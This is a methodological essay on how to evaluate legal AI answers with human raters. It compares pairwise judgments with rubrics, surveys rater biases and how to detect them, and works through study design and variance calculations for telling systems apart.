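Stanford Law School's news release, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, states that the researchers calibrated the AI answers to match the length and structure of human ones. The paper describes a looser control. The prompts asked for 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and allowed up to 155 if the question needed it. The researchers took this range from sample answers that the professors had submitted with their questions, not from the answers that the judges later saw, and they did not match the two answers in each pair.

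Length still mattered within this range. Salinas and colleagues used seven text features to predict which answer would win, and length was the strongest predictor. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other, measured on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Between otherwise equal answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Answers that were easier to read did slightly worse.

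AI answers won more often than the seven features predicted, so the features did not explain the whole preference. Salinas and colleagues infer that the content of the answers was at least partly responsible. This is plausible, but unmeasured differences in style could also have contributed. In the Stanford Law School podcast interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, senior author Julian Nyarko says that the AI answers were often more complete and covered exceptions, while the professors got straight to the point. If so, length and content are hard to separate here too. Rewriting the answers so that the shorter one becomes the longer one, as in JudgmentBench, would be a stronger test than a statistical adjustment.

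### The case for each method

Comparisons work well for ranking systems. They don't require anyone to define quality in advance, so a lawyer can reward a persuasive argument or a sensible strategy that no rubric includes. Nyarko compares this with judging creativity in paintings, where people may recognize the more creative of two without being able to list criteria. But without set criteria, irrelevant features can also influence the choice, and a preference recorded on its own doesn't show the reason for it.

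The main argument for rubrics is that they provide reasons. A developer who learns that a system lost 60% of its comparisons doesn't know what to fix, while a rubric may show that it missed the time limit in 15 of 50 answers. Others can also audit a rubric score by checking whether the answer really omits the time limit. Nagl considers these advantages decisive for exams, because examiners owe candidates the essential reasons for a grade.

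A rubric also supplies a fixed standard. An answer that earns 7 out of 10 keeps that score when a new system is added to the test, whereas a system's win rate depends on its opponents. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for which opponents a system faced, but the strengths it estimates are still relative, so two excellent systems can have the same gap between them as two poor ones.

Comparing answers is also a problem when more than one conclusion is defensible. Suppose two answers reach opposite conclusions on a contested point and are equally well argued, but 80% of lawyers agree with the first. If raters choose the conclusion they share, the first answer wins 80% of the time, although neither is wrong. Raters need to be told to compare the quality of the arguments instead, but their own views may still influence them.

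The time needed depends on how many systems a study includes. Four systems produce six pairs per question, so the 50 questions in the SyLeR evaluation would need 300 comparisons or 200 rubric scores. At the median times in JudgmentBench, that is about 10 hours for comparisons and 16 for rubric scores. Ten systems produce 45 pairs per question, and comparing them all would take about 72 hours, while rubric scoring would take 39. Researchers can skip many of the pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the missing results, but this makes the estimates less certain. Rubrics also take time to write.

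### When to combine them

Comparisons alone are enough for a narrow question, such as which of two versions of a system lawyers prefer. Rubrics alone suit questions about a minimum standard, such as whether a system reliably gives the right deadline. Most studies of legal AI are meant to establish both which system is better and whether its advice is safe to use, which is a reason to combine the methods.

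Raters can first check each answer for the few things it must get right: a defensible result, the correct authority, and any deadline or risk that could make the user lose a claim. They then compare the answers as a whole and write a sentence explaining each choice. In the tenancy case, an answer that cites section 21 instead of section 12 might beat one that wrongly lets the landlord charge for wear. The checks would still record that the winning answer cited the wrong section and left out the one-year limit.

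Including a lawyer's answer among the options gives the ranking a point of reference. Knowing that raters prefer a system's answer to a careful lawyer's half the time is more informative than knowing that they prefer it to an answer from another system of unknown quality. The lawyer should have realistic time and sources, and researchers should check the lawyer's answer for errors too.

Raters could also use the rubric while they compare answers, but there is little evidence that this helps. Nagl describes tests on American law exams in which a language model that compared scripts using the professor's rubric did no better than one that scored them with it. Nagl notes that nobody has tested comparisons against fixed sample answers with a reason for each criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to guide comparisons but did not test this with their lawyers.

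Comparisons can also expose gaps in a rubric. If lawyers repeatedly prefer the answer with the lower rubric score, researchers can read their reasons. When the lawyers cite something valuable that the rubric omits, such as a warning that suing would cost more than the deposit is worth, a specialist can add a criterion for it. When they can say only that the answer seemed more thorough, researchers should have an editor cut it to the length of the other answer without removing any legal point, then test whether the lawyers still prefer it.

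## Rater biases and how to detect them

Ratings are biased when an irrelevant feature pushes scores in one direction without a matching difference in the quality raters are supposed to judge. Raters who share a bias may agree closely or keep choosing the same answer in a pair, and averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias. To find a bias, researchers usually have to change the suspected cause and hold everything else constant.

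Much of the evidence comes from exams and other fields, and it may not carry over fully to AI legal answers.

| Bias | What moves the score | Source of the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | The rater's overall impression | AI legal answers, but only indirectly |
| Length and style | Word count, fluency, legal vocabulary | Law exams and comparisons of AI legal answers |
| Severity and drift | The rater's own standard and changes in it | Writing exams and other large exam programs |
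| Order and anchoring | The previous answer, a grade already seen, the reference answer | Essay grading, translation and LLM judges |
| Source knowledge | Who the rater thinks wrote the text | Legal documents with "AI" and "human" labels |

### Halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer influences its scores on separate dimensions. For example, a rater who likes a clear opening may read the legal argument more charitably and give it a higher score for logic.

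The SyLeR table shows the pattern a halo effect would produce. On correctness, logic, explanation and trust alike, SyLeR ranks first, followed by CoT-SFT, RAG-SFT and Naive SFT. This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, because four unrelated rankings of four systems would all match only once in 13,824 cases, and any two rows of the table have a correlation above 0.95.

But the systems may really rank in the same order on all four qualities. A system that finds the right statute can use it to state the law correctly, reason to a conclusion and explain that conclusion. The definitions that Zhang and colleagues gave their raters also overlap, since the trust question covers legal knowledge and the logic question covers legal reasoning. SyLeR's lead over Naive SFT is much larger on explanation than on correctness, so the raters probably didn't base all four scores only on one overall impression,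 though it could still have influenced each score.

Researchers can check for a halo effect using the individual scores they already have. They correlate one rater's correctness scores with the same rater's logic scores, and then with another rater's logic scores. Both correlations rise when more correct answers really are more logical, but only the first rises when a rater's personal impression of an answer affects both of their scores. If the correlations are 0.70 and 0.45, personal impressions account for about 25% of the variance in scores, assuming the raters' other errors are independent and their scores are equally spread out.

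This comparison cannot detect an impression that all the raters share. If SyLeR's headings ("Major premise", "Minor premise", "Conclusion") seemed rigorous to every rater, both correlations would rise. Detecting a shared halo effect requires answers that differ on only one dimension.

A researcher could start with a good answer to the tenant with the faded paint and write two altered versions. One cites section 21 instead of section 12. The other keeps the law and every step of the argument but uses tangled sentences. Each rater sees only one version, chosen at random. The results might look like this:

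| Version | Correctness | Logic | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wrong section number | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Tangled sentences | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

The wrong section number lowers correctness ratings by 1.2 points and logic ratings by 0.4. If the instructions told raters to judge logic as though the stated law were true, the drop in logic ratings is a halo effect, a third as large as the intended effect. The tangled sentences lower clarity ratings by 1.2 points and correctness ratings by 0.3, although the law is the same. The table omits trust because the test works only for dimensions that the alteration should not affect, and a wrong citation is a good reason to trust an answer less.

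Raters can reduce the halo effect by scoring all the answers on one dimension before starting the next, with the answers in a new order and their earlier scores hidden. Researchers can also give each dimension to different raters, which stops one score from influencing another. Both methods require reading every answer several times, and a rater who scores only logic may still be swayed by polished prose.

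### Length, fluency and legal vocabulary

Long answers look thorough, fluent text is easy to follow, and legal terms suggest training. Good answers often have all three features, so a hurried rater has some reason to rely on them. They bias the rating when they raise an answer's score without making it better.

Law exam grades rise with the use of legal jargon (*The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, Linn, Klein and Hart, 1972) and with length (*Speed Matters*, 2016), according to studies that Nagl cites. Linn, Klein and Hart also found that graders gave more credit for treating major issues than minor ones, so they were not simply rewarding vocabulary. A student who knows more law will probably write more and use more legal terms, so these correlations can't show how much of the higher grade was undeserved.

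Handwriting's effect on marks is easier to interpret as bias because handwriting adds no legal content. Nagl cites *On Writing Legibly* (2010), a psychology paper that attributes higher marks for legible writing to how easy it is to read. AI answers are typed, but headings and short paragraphs may also raise their ratings by making them easier to read.

The contract law professors' comparisons are the most useful recent evidence on AI legal answers. Apart from length, no text feature that Salinas and colleagues measured was associated with more wins, including a confident tone and what they call legal anchors. Answers with more questions and teaching prompts won less often. The older finding on jargon may therefore not apply to professors choosing between answers of about 90 words, though legal anchors are not the same as jargon and these results are only correlations.

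Salinas and colleagues also considered whether AI answers were good enough to satisfy an average professor but had flaws that the best professors would notice. They used the win rate of each professor's own answers as a rough measure of how good a judge that professor was. Professors with higher win rates did not judge detectably differently from the rest, but with only 16 professors, a moderate difference would be easy to miss. The result could also mean either that the AI answers were good or that their style appealed to everyone.

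Changing the text of the answers gives clearer evidence of rater bias. In JudgmentBench, lawyers no longer preferred the better answers once the weaker ones were longer. Nagl proposes testing LLM judges with a wider set of altered answers and deciding in advance how much the score may change. Researchers can use the same method with human raters.

| Change to the tenancy answer | Permitted effect on correctness and logic | What another result suggests |
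|---|---|---|
| Repeat the conclusion and add general remarks about renting | No increase | Raters reward length |
| Replace "can't charge you for faded paint" with "is precluded from effecting deductions in respect of faded paint" | No change | Raters reward legal vocabulary, or penalize it |
| Rewrite the answer in clumsy but accurate sentences | No change | Raters reward fluency |
| Delete the step that classifies faded paint as ordinary wear | Decrease | Raters overlook missing steps |
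| Add an invented court decision | No increase | Raters reward citations without opening them |

The easiest remedy is to ask every system and every human author for the same format and range of lengths. Cutting finished answers to equal length is riskier, because the cut may remove an exception or a deadline. Adjusting scores statistically for length is risky too. If some answers are longer because they include the tenant's one-year limit, the adjustment removes credit they deserve. It is better to report results with and without the adjustment, and to use altered answers to find out which results are more accurate.

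### Severity and drift

Two raters can see the same strengths and faults in an answer and still score it differently, because one demands more for a 4. Nagl notes that raters differ in severity even when they use a rubric, citing research on writing exams among other work.

A rater's severity doesn't affect the ranking if every rater scores every system on the same questions, since a severe rater lowers all the systems' scores. If each of the three raters in the SyLeR study scored all the responses, differences in severity could have changed the means without favoring any system. Severity can affect the ranking when different raters score different answers, which is often unavoidable because lawyers' time is expensive.

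The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical method for separating severity from quality. Each influence on the score, such as the answer, the rater or the dimension, is a facet with its own value on a common scale. For a yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer is acceptable, the simplest version is

ln(odds of "acceptable") = answer quality − rater severity

Suppose raters A and B both judge the same 60 answers.

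| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 30 | 12 |
| A rejects | 4 | 14 |

The 44 answers on which they agree don't show who is more severe. On the other 16, A was the one who accepted the answer 12 times and B only 4 times, which is odds of 3 to 1. If an answer has quality *q* and the raters have severities *a* and *b*, the model gives these odds as

*e*^(*q* − *a*) / *e*^(*q* − *b*) = *e*^(*b* − *a*)

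The quality *q* cancels out, so the comparison works whether the answers were good or bad. B's extra severity is *b* − *a* = ln 3, or about 1.10.

Now suppose A judges only system X and accepts 75% of its answers, while B judges only system Y and accepts 50%. The log-odds of acceptance are ln 3 = 1.10 for X and ln 1 = 0 for Y. The difference of 1.10 equals B's extra severity, so if answers from the same system vary little in quality, the model estimates that the two systems are equally good despite X's higher acceptance rate.

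With only 16 split decisions, the estimate of B's severity is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2.2, so X could be better than, equal to or worse than Y. A study that depends on this correction needs many more answers judged by both raters. If no shared answers had linked A and B, either directly or through other raters, the model could not have separated a severe rater from a weak system.

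For scores from 1 to 5, the model uses a similar equation for each step between neighboring scores:

ln(probability of score *k* / probability of score *k* − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty of the dimension − difficulty of the step

If rater A is equally likely to give an answer a 4 or a 5, rater B is three times as likely to give it a 4 as a 5. The model gives each step on the scale its own difficulty, so it doesn't assume that the points are evenly spaced.

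The model assumes that a rater is equally severe with every answer. Examiner A in the Thai study broke this assumption by being harsh only on the three answers that omitted a section number. Treating that examiner as generally severe would have wrongly raised the other 12 scores. Researchers should therefore look at the scores the model predicts badly before correcting any.

Drift is a change in a rater's severity over time, for example because the rater gets tired or used to weak answers. Nagl explains that large exam programs look for drift by hiding scripts with known scores among the others. A legal study could have a panel score some answers in advance and then give them to each rater at the start, middle and end. If a rater scores these answers 0.1 points below the panel on Monday and 0.5 points below on Friday, the rater has become 0.4 points more severe. If that rater scored system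 X on Monday and system Y on Friday, X would gain an undeserved lead of 0.4 points.

Mixing the systems in random order within each session spreads rater drift evenly among them. Shorter sessions should reduce fatigue. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of AI performance on Indian law exams, limited how many scripts each volunteer expert had to grade, though the stated reason was to respect the experts' time. Automated scoring needs the same checks. Nagl cites a study of essay scoring in which model updates changed the severity of LLM judges by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

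### Order and anchoring

An answer's score can depend on what the rater read just before it. An average answer may look better after a terrible one, which is a contrast effect. A rater may also give an answer a score close to the previous one, which is an assimilation effect. These effects shift scores in opposite directions, so a study could find no average effect even if both occur.

Contrast effects and anchoring both have some support outside legal AI. Translations got slightly lower scores next to a stronger one, which is a small contrast effect. Nagl reports that essay graders are drawn toward a grade they have already seen, and cites Attali's *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2011) and a study of double marking.

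The SyLeR raters scored four responses to each question, but Zhang and colleagues do not state the order in which raters saw them. If Naive SFT's plain advice always came just before SyLeR's structured response, the contrast could have widened the gap between their scores.

To test whether the previous answer affects a rater's score, researchers can place the same average answer after a strong one for half the raters and after a weak one for the other half. If a completed study used a random order, they can instead check whether scores rise or fall with the quality of the previous answer. They should measure that quality by other raters' scores, because a rater's own previous score also reflects the rater's severity and mood that day. The remedy is to give each rater a different random order, ideally with each system following every other equally often. In pairwise comparisons, researchers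 can instead vary which answer appears on the left, as Salinas and colleagues did.

#### A grade already seen

A second rater who sees the first rater's score may use it as an anchor, meaning a starting point from which people adjust too little. A double-marking study that Nagl cites found that second graders agree with the first grade more often when they see it. This makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. If two raters would have been 2 points apart and the second moves halfway toward the first, the gap shrinks to 1 point, although neither has learned anything about the answer.

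Readers should be careful with agreement figures from official exams, because two similar grades are not always independent judgments. German federal constitutional law, for example, allows a second examiner to see the first examiner's grade.

A direct test for anchoring is to show raters an invented first score, sometimes 2 and sometimes 4, for the same answer. If their mean scores are then 3.2 and 3.8, the 2-point difference in the invented score has moved their ratings by 0.6 points, or 30% of that difference. To prevent this, a study should record each rater's score before revealing anyone else's. Nagl likewise recommends that examiners form a view before seeing a grade suggested by a language model.

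#### A reference answer

A reference answer helps raters catch errors, but reading it first may also make its line of argument seem like the only natural one. The closest evidence comes from BenGER, the German collection of exam cases, where an LLM judge compared answers with a reference solution. The judge's disagreements with human graders were largest on presentation and on results reached by a different line of reasoning. People may be better at recognizing such alternatives, though the SyLeR definition of correctness also rewarded closeness to the reference.

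Researchers can measure the effect of a reference answer by showing it to half the raters at the start and to the other half only after they have recorded a score. The test should include both wrong answers and defensible answers that differ from the reference. Suppose the reference lowers the mean score of the wrong answers from 3.5 to 2.0 and that of the defensible ones from 4.2 to 3.4. The reference has made raters much better at spotting errors, but it has also led them to take 0.8 points off sound answers for being different.

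One remedy is to have specialists score the answer before they read the reference, and change their score afterwards only if they give a written reason. However, they may keep a first score that was wrong. Raters who can't score without the reference still need a list of other defensible answers.

### Labels that name the source

Raters who know or suspect who wrote an answer may judge the author instead of the text. Nagl cites studies that found that grades in German state law exams differed by the candidate's gender and the origin of their name. Those differences alone don't prove that graders were biased, because the groups' answers may also have differed.

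An experiment can rule out that explanation by putting different labels on the same text. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, did this with 42 law students and 33 lawyers recruited through a Czech university and social media. The participants scored two documents, of about 200 and 250 words, in which a tenant acknowledges a debt. People had written both, but each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated document" and the other labelled "human-crafted document".

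| Group | Shorter document | Longer document |
|---|---|---|
| 39 participants | "AI" label: 4.00 | "Human" label: 4.87 |
| 36 participants | "Human" label: 4.50 | "AI" label: 4.44 |

These are mean correctness scores from 1 to 5. Since each participant scored both documents, the difference between a participant's two scores doesn't depend on that person's severity. If the human label adds *H* points and the longer document earns *D* more than the shorter one, then

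*H* + *D* = 4.87 − 4.00 = 0.87

*H* − *D* = 4.50 − 4.44 = 0.06

The label therefore makes a difference of about 0.47 points, and the longer document scores about 0.4 points higher. The label's effect is nearly twice SyLeR's 0.24-point lead over CoT-SFT on correctness, although the tasks and raters were different. The longer document's advantage can't be attributed to length alone, because that document also had more detail and the shorter one contained a deliberate grammatical error.

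The same calculation gives a label effect of 0.56 points on language quality. One false belief about the author thus lowered scores on two dimensions, much as a halo effect would. In their comments, participants criticized form and wording more often under the AI label, and one called a paragraph "artificial". Nobody complained under either label that a document failed to meet the legal requirements. Narrow questions with a definite answer may therefore be less prone to this bias than general scores, but Harasta and colleagues did not test the differences between types of comment.

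Law students reacted more strongly to the label than lawyers did (0.62 points against 0.31 on correctness), but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels were highlighted in color at the top and bottom of each page, which made them hard to miss. The questions about the "AI" document always came first, so an order effect could explain part of the result. The experiment took place in early 2024, and lawyers who now use AI every day may react differently.

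The direction of a label effect also varies. Harasta and colleagues list studies in which people gave lower ratings to emails, music, translations and news articles when they thought AI had produced them. But they cite an experiment in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to one person's when they believed the algorithm combined many people's estimates. Among lay readers of legal advice, there was only weak evidence that showing the source changed the gap between ChatGPT and lawyers.

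Knowing the source can also make raters react more strongly to an error. Harasta and colleagues describe research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after both made the same mistake. A rater who finds an invented case in an early answer with an AI label may distrust later ones too, even if they come from a different system.

### Style that defeats blinding

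Hiding the source of an answer still leaves clues in its text. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* describes a blind method under which evaluators could not tell human scripts from AI scripts. Researchers can test such a claim by asking raters, after all scoring is finished, to guess who wrote each answer. With 50 answers, half by people and half by AI, random guessing would get about 25 right. A rater would get 33 or more right by luck less than 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the blinding failed.

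Raters may guess correctly whether AI or a person wrote an answer because one source really is better, so a link between their guesses and their scores may reflect quality rather than bias. To rule this out, researchers can compare the scores a single answer gets from raters who thought AI wrote it and from raters who thought a person did. The answer's quality can't explain a gap between the two groups, but raters who dislike an answer may attribute it to AI for that reason. To find out whether the belief changes the score, researchers have to show a separate group answers with true and false source labels assigned at random, and tell the participants afterwards that some labels were false.

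A common template for headings, citations and paragraphs removes the most obvious clues to an answer's source. Salinas and colleagues standardized the formatting but kept words of encouragement and praise, which are typical of AI answers but often appeared in the professors' answers too. Removing every such trait would make the rated answers differ from what a reader would actually receive. For SyLeR, removing the three headings would make the comparison fairer on legal content but hide a feature that may help users. A study could test both versions and report how much of SyLeR's lead depends on the headings.

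### Raters with a stake

A rater may want a particular result, for example because they helped build a system, work for its maker or fear that it will replace them. This can bias their ratings even if they don't cheat, because they may look harder for errors in one system's answers or resolve doubtful cases in the other's favor.

Salinas and colleagues did not let the law professors judge their own answers. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the professors still co-wrote the study and judged their own profession.

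Researchers can measure the effect by having outsiders score the same answers and comparing the gaps between systems. Suppose a company's lawyers give its system a mean of 4.6 and a competitor's 4.0, while independent lawyers give them 4.3 and 4.1. The gap is 0.6 points for the company's lawyers and 0.2 for the independent lawyers, so 0.4 points are associated with having a stake in the result. This can't be explained by one group scoring more strictly overall, because that would move both systems' scores in the same direction. The two groups may still differ in training or in what they consider a good answer, so they should have similar experience and the same instructions.

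The best way to avoid conflicts of interest is to use independent raters, if the budget allows. If only insiders have the necessary expertise, researchers should disclose the insiders' interests, keep them from scoring their own work and have outsiders score a random sample of the same answers. Raters also shouldn't know which system the researchers hope will win, and their pay shouldn't depend on the result.

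## Designing a study that can tell systems apart

Even with unbiased raters, a study may fail to show which system is better if it has too few raters or too few scored answers. Suppose a legal advice service drafts replies with an AI system and is considering switching to a rival. Two cheaper systems are also available. Switching is expensive, so the service would do it only for an average gain of about 0.35 points in correctness on a five-point scale, equivalent to raising 35 answers in 100 by one point. It also wants no increase in answers that could cause a client to lose a claim.

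### The decision and the questions

Writing this decision down first settles much of the design. Correctness becomes the main dimension, and the main comparison is between the rival and the current system. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, also puts defining the objectives in its first stage, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

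The service must also decide how far the result should generalize, both to other questions and to other raters. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces separate guidance from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The service needs to know generalized accuracy because its clients will ask new questions. As for raters, a firm may care only what its own three partners think, but the advice service wants a result that would hold with other competent lawyers.

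It therefore draws 100 questions at random from last year's inquiries, in proportion to each area of law, and removes near-duplicates. Five versions of one deposit dispute are worth less than five separate disputes, since a system that gets one version wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated tests with groups of related questions. The correct standard error of a system's mean score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one from a formula that ignored the groups. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance.)

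Each system answers with the settings clients would get. Reducing the randomness of a system's output would make the scores steadier, but Mandujano Reyes advises against it because the test would then measure a different system from the one in use.

### Dimensions, pilot and training

Raters score correctness, logic, explanation and trust from 1 to 5, and each point on the scale has a description. They also mark, yes or no, whether a client who follows the answer could lose money or a right.

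A pilot on ten other questions shows whether these instructions work. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilots for their study of medical answers and asked physicians to explain large disagreements. They also gave the physicians a codebook, which stayed open during the task, with definitions and worked examples. The advice service can use its pilot to time the work and find scale points that nobody uses. It then corrects the instructions, freezes them and leaves the pilot scores out of the final result, because raters gave those scores under the earlier instructions.

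Training can use the same pilot answers. Raters score them alone, compare their reasons, and then practice on a few more. The aim is for raters to interpret the scale the same way, so a trainer should correct a rater who overlooks that a statute has been repealed, but should not push everyone toward one view of an unsettled point.

### Blinding, order and repeats

Someone who is not a rater removes the systems' names, puts the answers in a common format and gives each answer a random code. Every rater gets the questions in a different random order. The four answers to each question stay together to save research time, as in Bologna and colleagues' study.

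The order of the four answers should vary too. For systems A to D, the service can rotate through the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these four, each system appears once in every position and once directly after every other system.

At the end, each rater scores the answers to five questions again without knowing that they are repeats. With four answers per question and six raters, this produces 120 pairs of scores. Bologna and colleagues repeated only six answers per physician under each method and could draw no firm conclusion about consistency. Half the variance of the differences between first and second scores estimates the variance due to raters' own inconsistency. The repeats shouldn't count as extra data in the main comparison. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error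 too small.

A null test is another useful check. One system answers the same questions twice, and raters see the two sets of answers under different codes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to check an evaluation when there is no true effect. If raters score one set 0.2 points above the other, a rival system's lead of 0.2 points is weak evidence that it is better. The service can save time by running this test on a subset of questions.

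Before the main scoring starts, the service records its analysis plan, including how it will treat skipped answers and when it will stop collecting scores. Otherwise it might add two raters when a result falls just short of significance, then stop as soon as the result looks convincing, which raises the risk of a false positive.

### Why difficulty and severity cancel

In a crossed design, every rater scores every system on the same questions. Suppose system X deserves an average of 4.5 and system Y 4.2. A hard question lowers both scores by 0.8, and a severe rater lowers both by another 0.4. The rater gives 3.3 and 3.0 (allowing decimals for simplicity), and the difference is still 0.3. A rater's unusual severity on one question also cancels out if it affects both systems equally.

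*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) covers psychology experiments in which participants respond to a set of words or faces under two conditions. It shows that the standard error of a crossed comparison increases with variation in how participants react to the two conditions, but not with variation in their average responses.

When the same raters score two systems' answers to the same legal questions, two kinds of variation do not cancel. Question-by-system variance arises when a system does unusually well or badly on particular questions, for example because it retrieves the wrong statute for one. Rater-by-system variance arises when raters differ in how much they favor a system, perhaps because one likes its headings and another finds them irritating. Differences in leniency also cancel less fully near the top of the scale, because a lenient rater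 may give both answers a 5 even if one is better.

Severity and difficulty still matter for absolute claims, such as whether the rival's mean is above 4, because a lenient panel alone could produce that result. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, separates relative error, which changes the order of the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all the scores up or down.

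### How precise the comparison is

For *Q* questions and *R* raters in a crossed design, the variance of the difference between two systems' mean scores is

variance = 2 × (*a*/*Q* + *b*/*R* + *c*/(*Q* × *R*))

Here *a* is the question-by-system variance, *b* the rater-by-system variance and *c* the residual, which covers slips and a particular rater's reaction to a particular answer. Averaging over more questions reduces the contribution of *a*, averaging over more raters reduces that of *b*, and either reduces that of *c*. The factor of 2 appears because each of the two systems contributes its own errors. The formula is equivalent to the one Judd and colleagues give for a fully crossed design.

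Zhang and colleagues published only mean scores, so nobody can calculate *a*, *b* and *c* for the SyLeR study from its paper. The values here are assumptions: *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.40. With 50 questions and three raters, as in that study,

variance = 2 × (0.30/50 + 0.02/3 + 0.40/150) = 2 × (0.0060 + 0.0067 + 0.0027) = 0.031

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.18. SyLeR's lead over CoT-SFT in correctness was 0.24, and a 95% confidence interval based on the normal distribution would run from about −0.10 to 0.58. On these assumptions, the lead is not distinguishable from chance. With 100 questions and six raters, the standard error would fall to about 0.12 and the interval would run from 0.01 to 0.47.

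Both intervals are too narrow. Three or six people give a poor estimate of how much lawyers in general differ, and the normal distribution ignores that uncertainty. Judd and colleagues instead use the *t* distribution, with Satterthwaite's approximation to account for the small number of raters. For two systems and the assumed values, this increases the margin from 0.34 to about 0.45 with three raters, and from 0.23 to about 0.25 with six. A lead of 0.24 would then be smaller than the margin in both studies, though only slightly smaller with six raters.

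Whether a lead counts as clear also depends on the claim. Researchers who want to describe only the questions or raters they used can leave out some of the variation. For 50 questions and three raters, normal intervals give these margins.

| Claim | Standard error | 95% margin | Is a lead of 0.24 clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About these questions and these raters | 0.07 | 0.14 | Yes |
| About similar questions, with these raters | 0.13 | 0.26 | No |
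| About these questions, with similar raters | 0.14 | 0.27 | No |
| About similar questions and similar raters | 0.18 | 0.34 | No |

Three law graduates could really have found SyLeR's 50 answers more correct, but the study is too small to show that other graduates would prefer SyLeR's answers on a different set of questions.

The crossed design already makes comparisons much more precise, because all systems share the same questions and raters, so differences in question difficulty and rater severity cancel. If each system had its own 50 questions and its own three raters, the standard error would be 0.37 instead of 0.18, assuming variances of 0.20 for question difficulty and 0.15 for rater severity. The gain varies in practice. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions, and using the same questions for all of them lowered the standard error of a difference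 from about 0.016 to 0.013.

### Why more questions can't replace raters

With three raters, the *b* term adds 2 × 0.02/3 = 0.013 to the variance no matter how many questions they score, so the standard error cannot fall below about 0.12.

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found an extreme case of results that depended on the choice of raters. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored how well emojis from eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 19 differed significantly when the test treated only the sentences as a sample, but none did when it treated the raters as a sample too. Dropping each rater in turn changed the top-ranked system in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

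Their published analysis implies a *b* of about 0.07, more than three times the value assumed for legal answers. Lawyers checking a statute should agree more than people judging emojis, but agreement on trust may be closer to agreement on emojis. With *b* = 0.07, even the study with 100 questions and six raters would have a standard error of about 0.18. A pilot with six people can't estimate *b* well, so the service should repeat its calculation with low and high values.

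A study just large enough for a lead of a given size to reach significance is too small to detect a true lead of that size reliably. If SyLeR's true lead were 0.24, about half of all studies with 100 questions and six raters would miss it by chance. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 200 questions and 10 raters, or slightly more with *t* intervals.

### Incomplete designs

If six raters each score four answers to 100 questions, they produce 2,400 sets of scores, but few lawyers have time to score 400 answers each. The service can instead assign each question to three of the six, as long as those three score all four systems on it. Differences in severity still cancel, because each comparison is between scores from the same rater on the same question. If *k* raters score each question and the work is shared equally, the last term of the formula becomes *c*/(*Q* × *k*) and the others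 stay the same.

| Design | Answers per rater | Total answers scored | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, all 3 raters | 200 | 600 | 0.175 |
| 100 questions, all 3 raters | 400 | 1,200 | 0.148 |
| 100 questions, all 6 raters | 400 | 2,400 | 0.118 |
| 100 questions, 3 of 6 raters each | 200 | 1,200 | 0.124 |
| 100 questions, 3 of 12 raters each | 100 | 1,200 | 0.110 |

If six raters each score half as much, the standard error barely changes. Splitting the full workload among 12 people gives a better result than having six people score everything. For the advice service, it is enough for three of the six raters to score each question. If the rival's true lead is 0.35, the study has roughly a 75% chance of detecting it with a *t* interval.

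Bologna and colleagues split the questions evenly between two groups of three physicians. This works for comparing systems, but the groups shared no questions, so nobody could tell whether one group rated more severely or had harder questions. Rotating raters among groups avoids this problem. Six raters can form 20 different groups of three. If each group rates a different set of five questions, every rater scores 50 questions and every pair shares 20.

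If each rater scored only some of the systems, differences in rater severity could affect the comparison between systems. Skipped answers can cause the same problem. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. The advice service can allow this too, but a rater who skips a question should skip all four answers to it.

The analysis needs to account for who gave each score, which is another reason to keep a code for each rater. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using safety ratings of conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.045 when they tracked raters across items and 0.019 when they did not. For online comments that raters had scored in batches, accounting for the batches in the simulation raised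 the number of ratings that several measures needed to reach significance from 500 to 2,500.

### Mixed models for ordered scores

A difference in means with a *t* interval is easy to explain, but it treats the points on the scale as evenly spaced. An ordinal mixed model estimates the spacing, as the ordered-probit model does, and can also handle missing scores. For each score *k* from 1 to 4, one common version is

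ln(probability of a score above *k* / probability of *k* or lower) = system + question + rater + question-by-system + rater-by-system − threshold *k*

The system term is a fixed effect, a separate value for each system that the study is designed to estimate. The question and rater terms are random effects, so the model treats the questions and raters as draws from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The four thresholds are the cut points between neighboring scores.

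If the rival's system term is 0.7 higher, its odds of exceeding any given score are about twice as high (*e*^0.7 ≈ 2). For a typical question and rater, if the first system has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or 5, the rival has a 67% chance.

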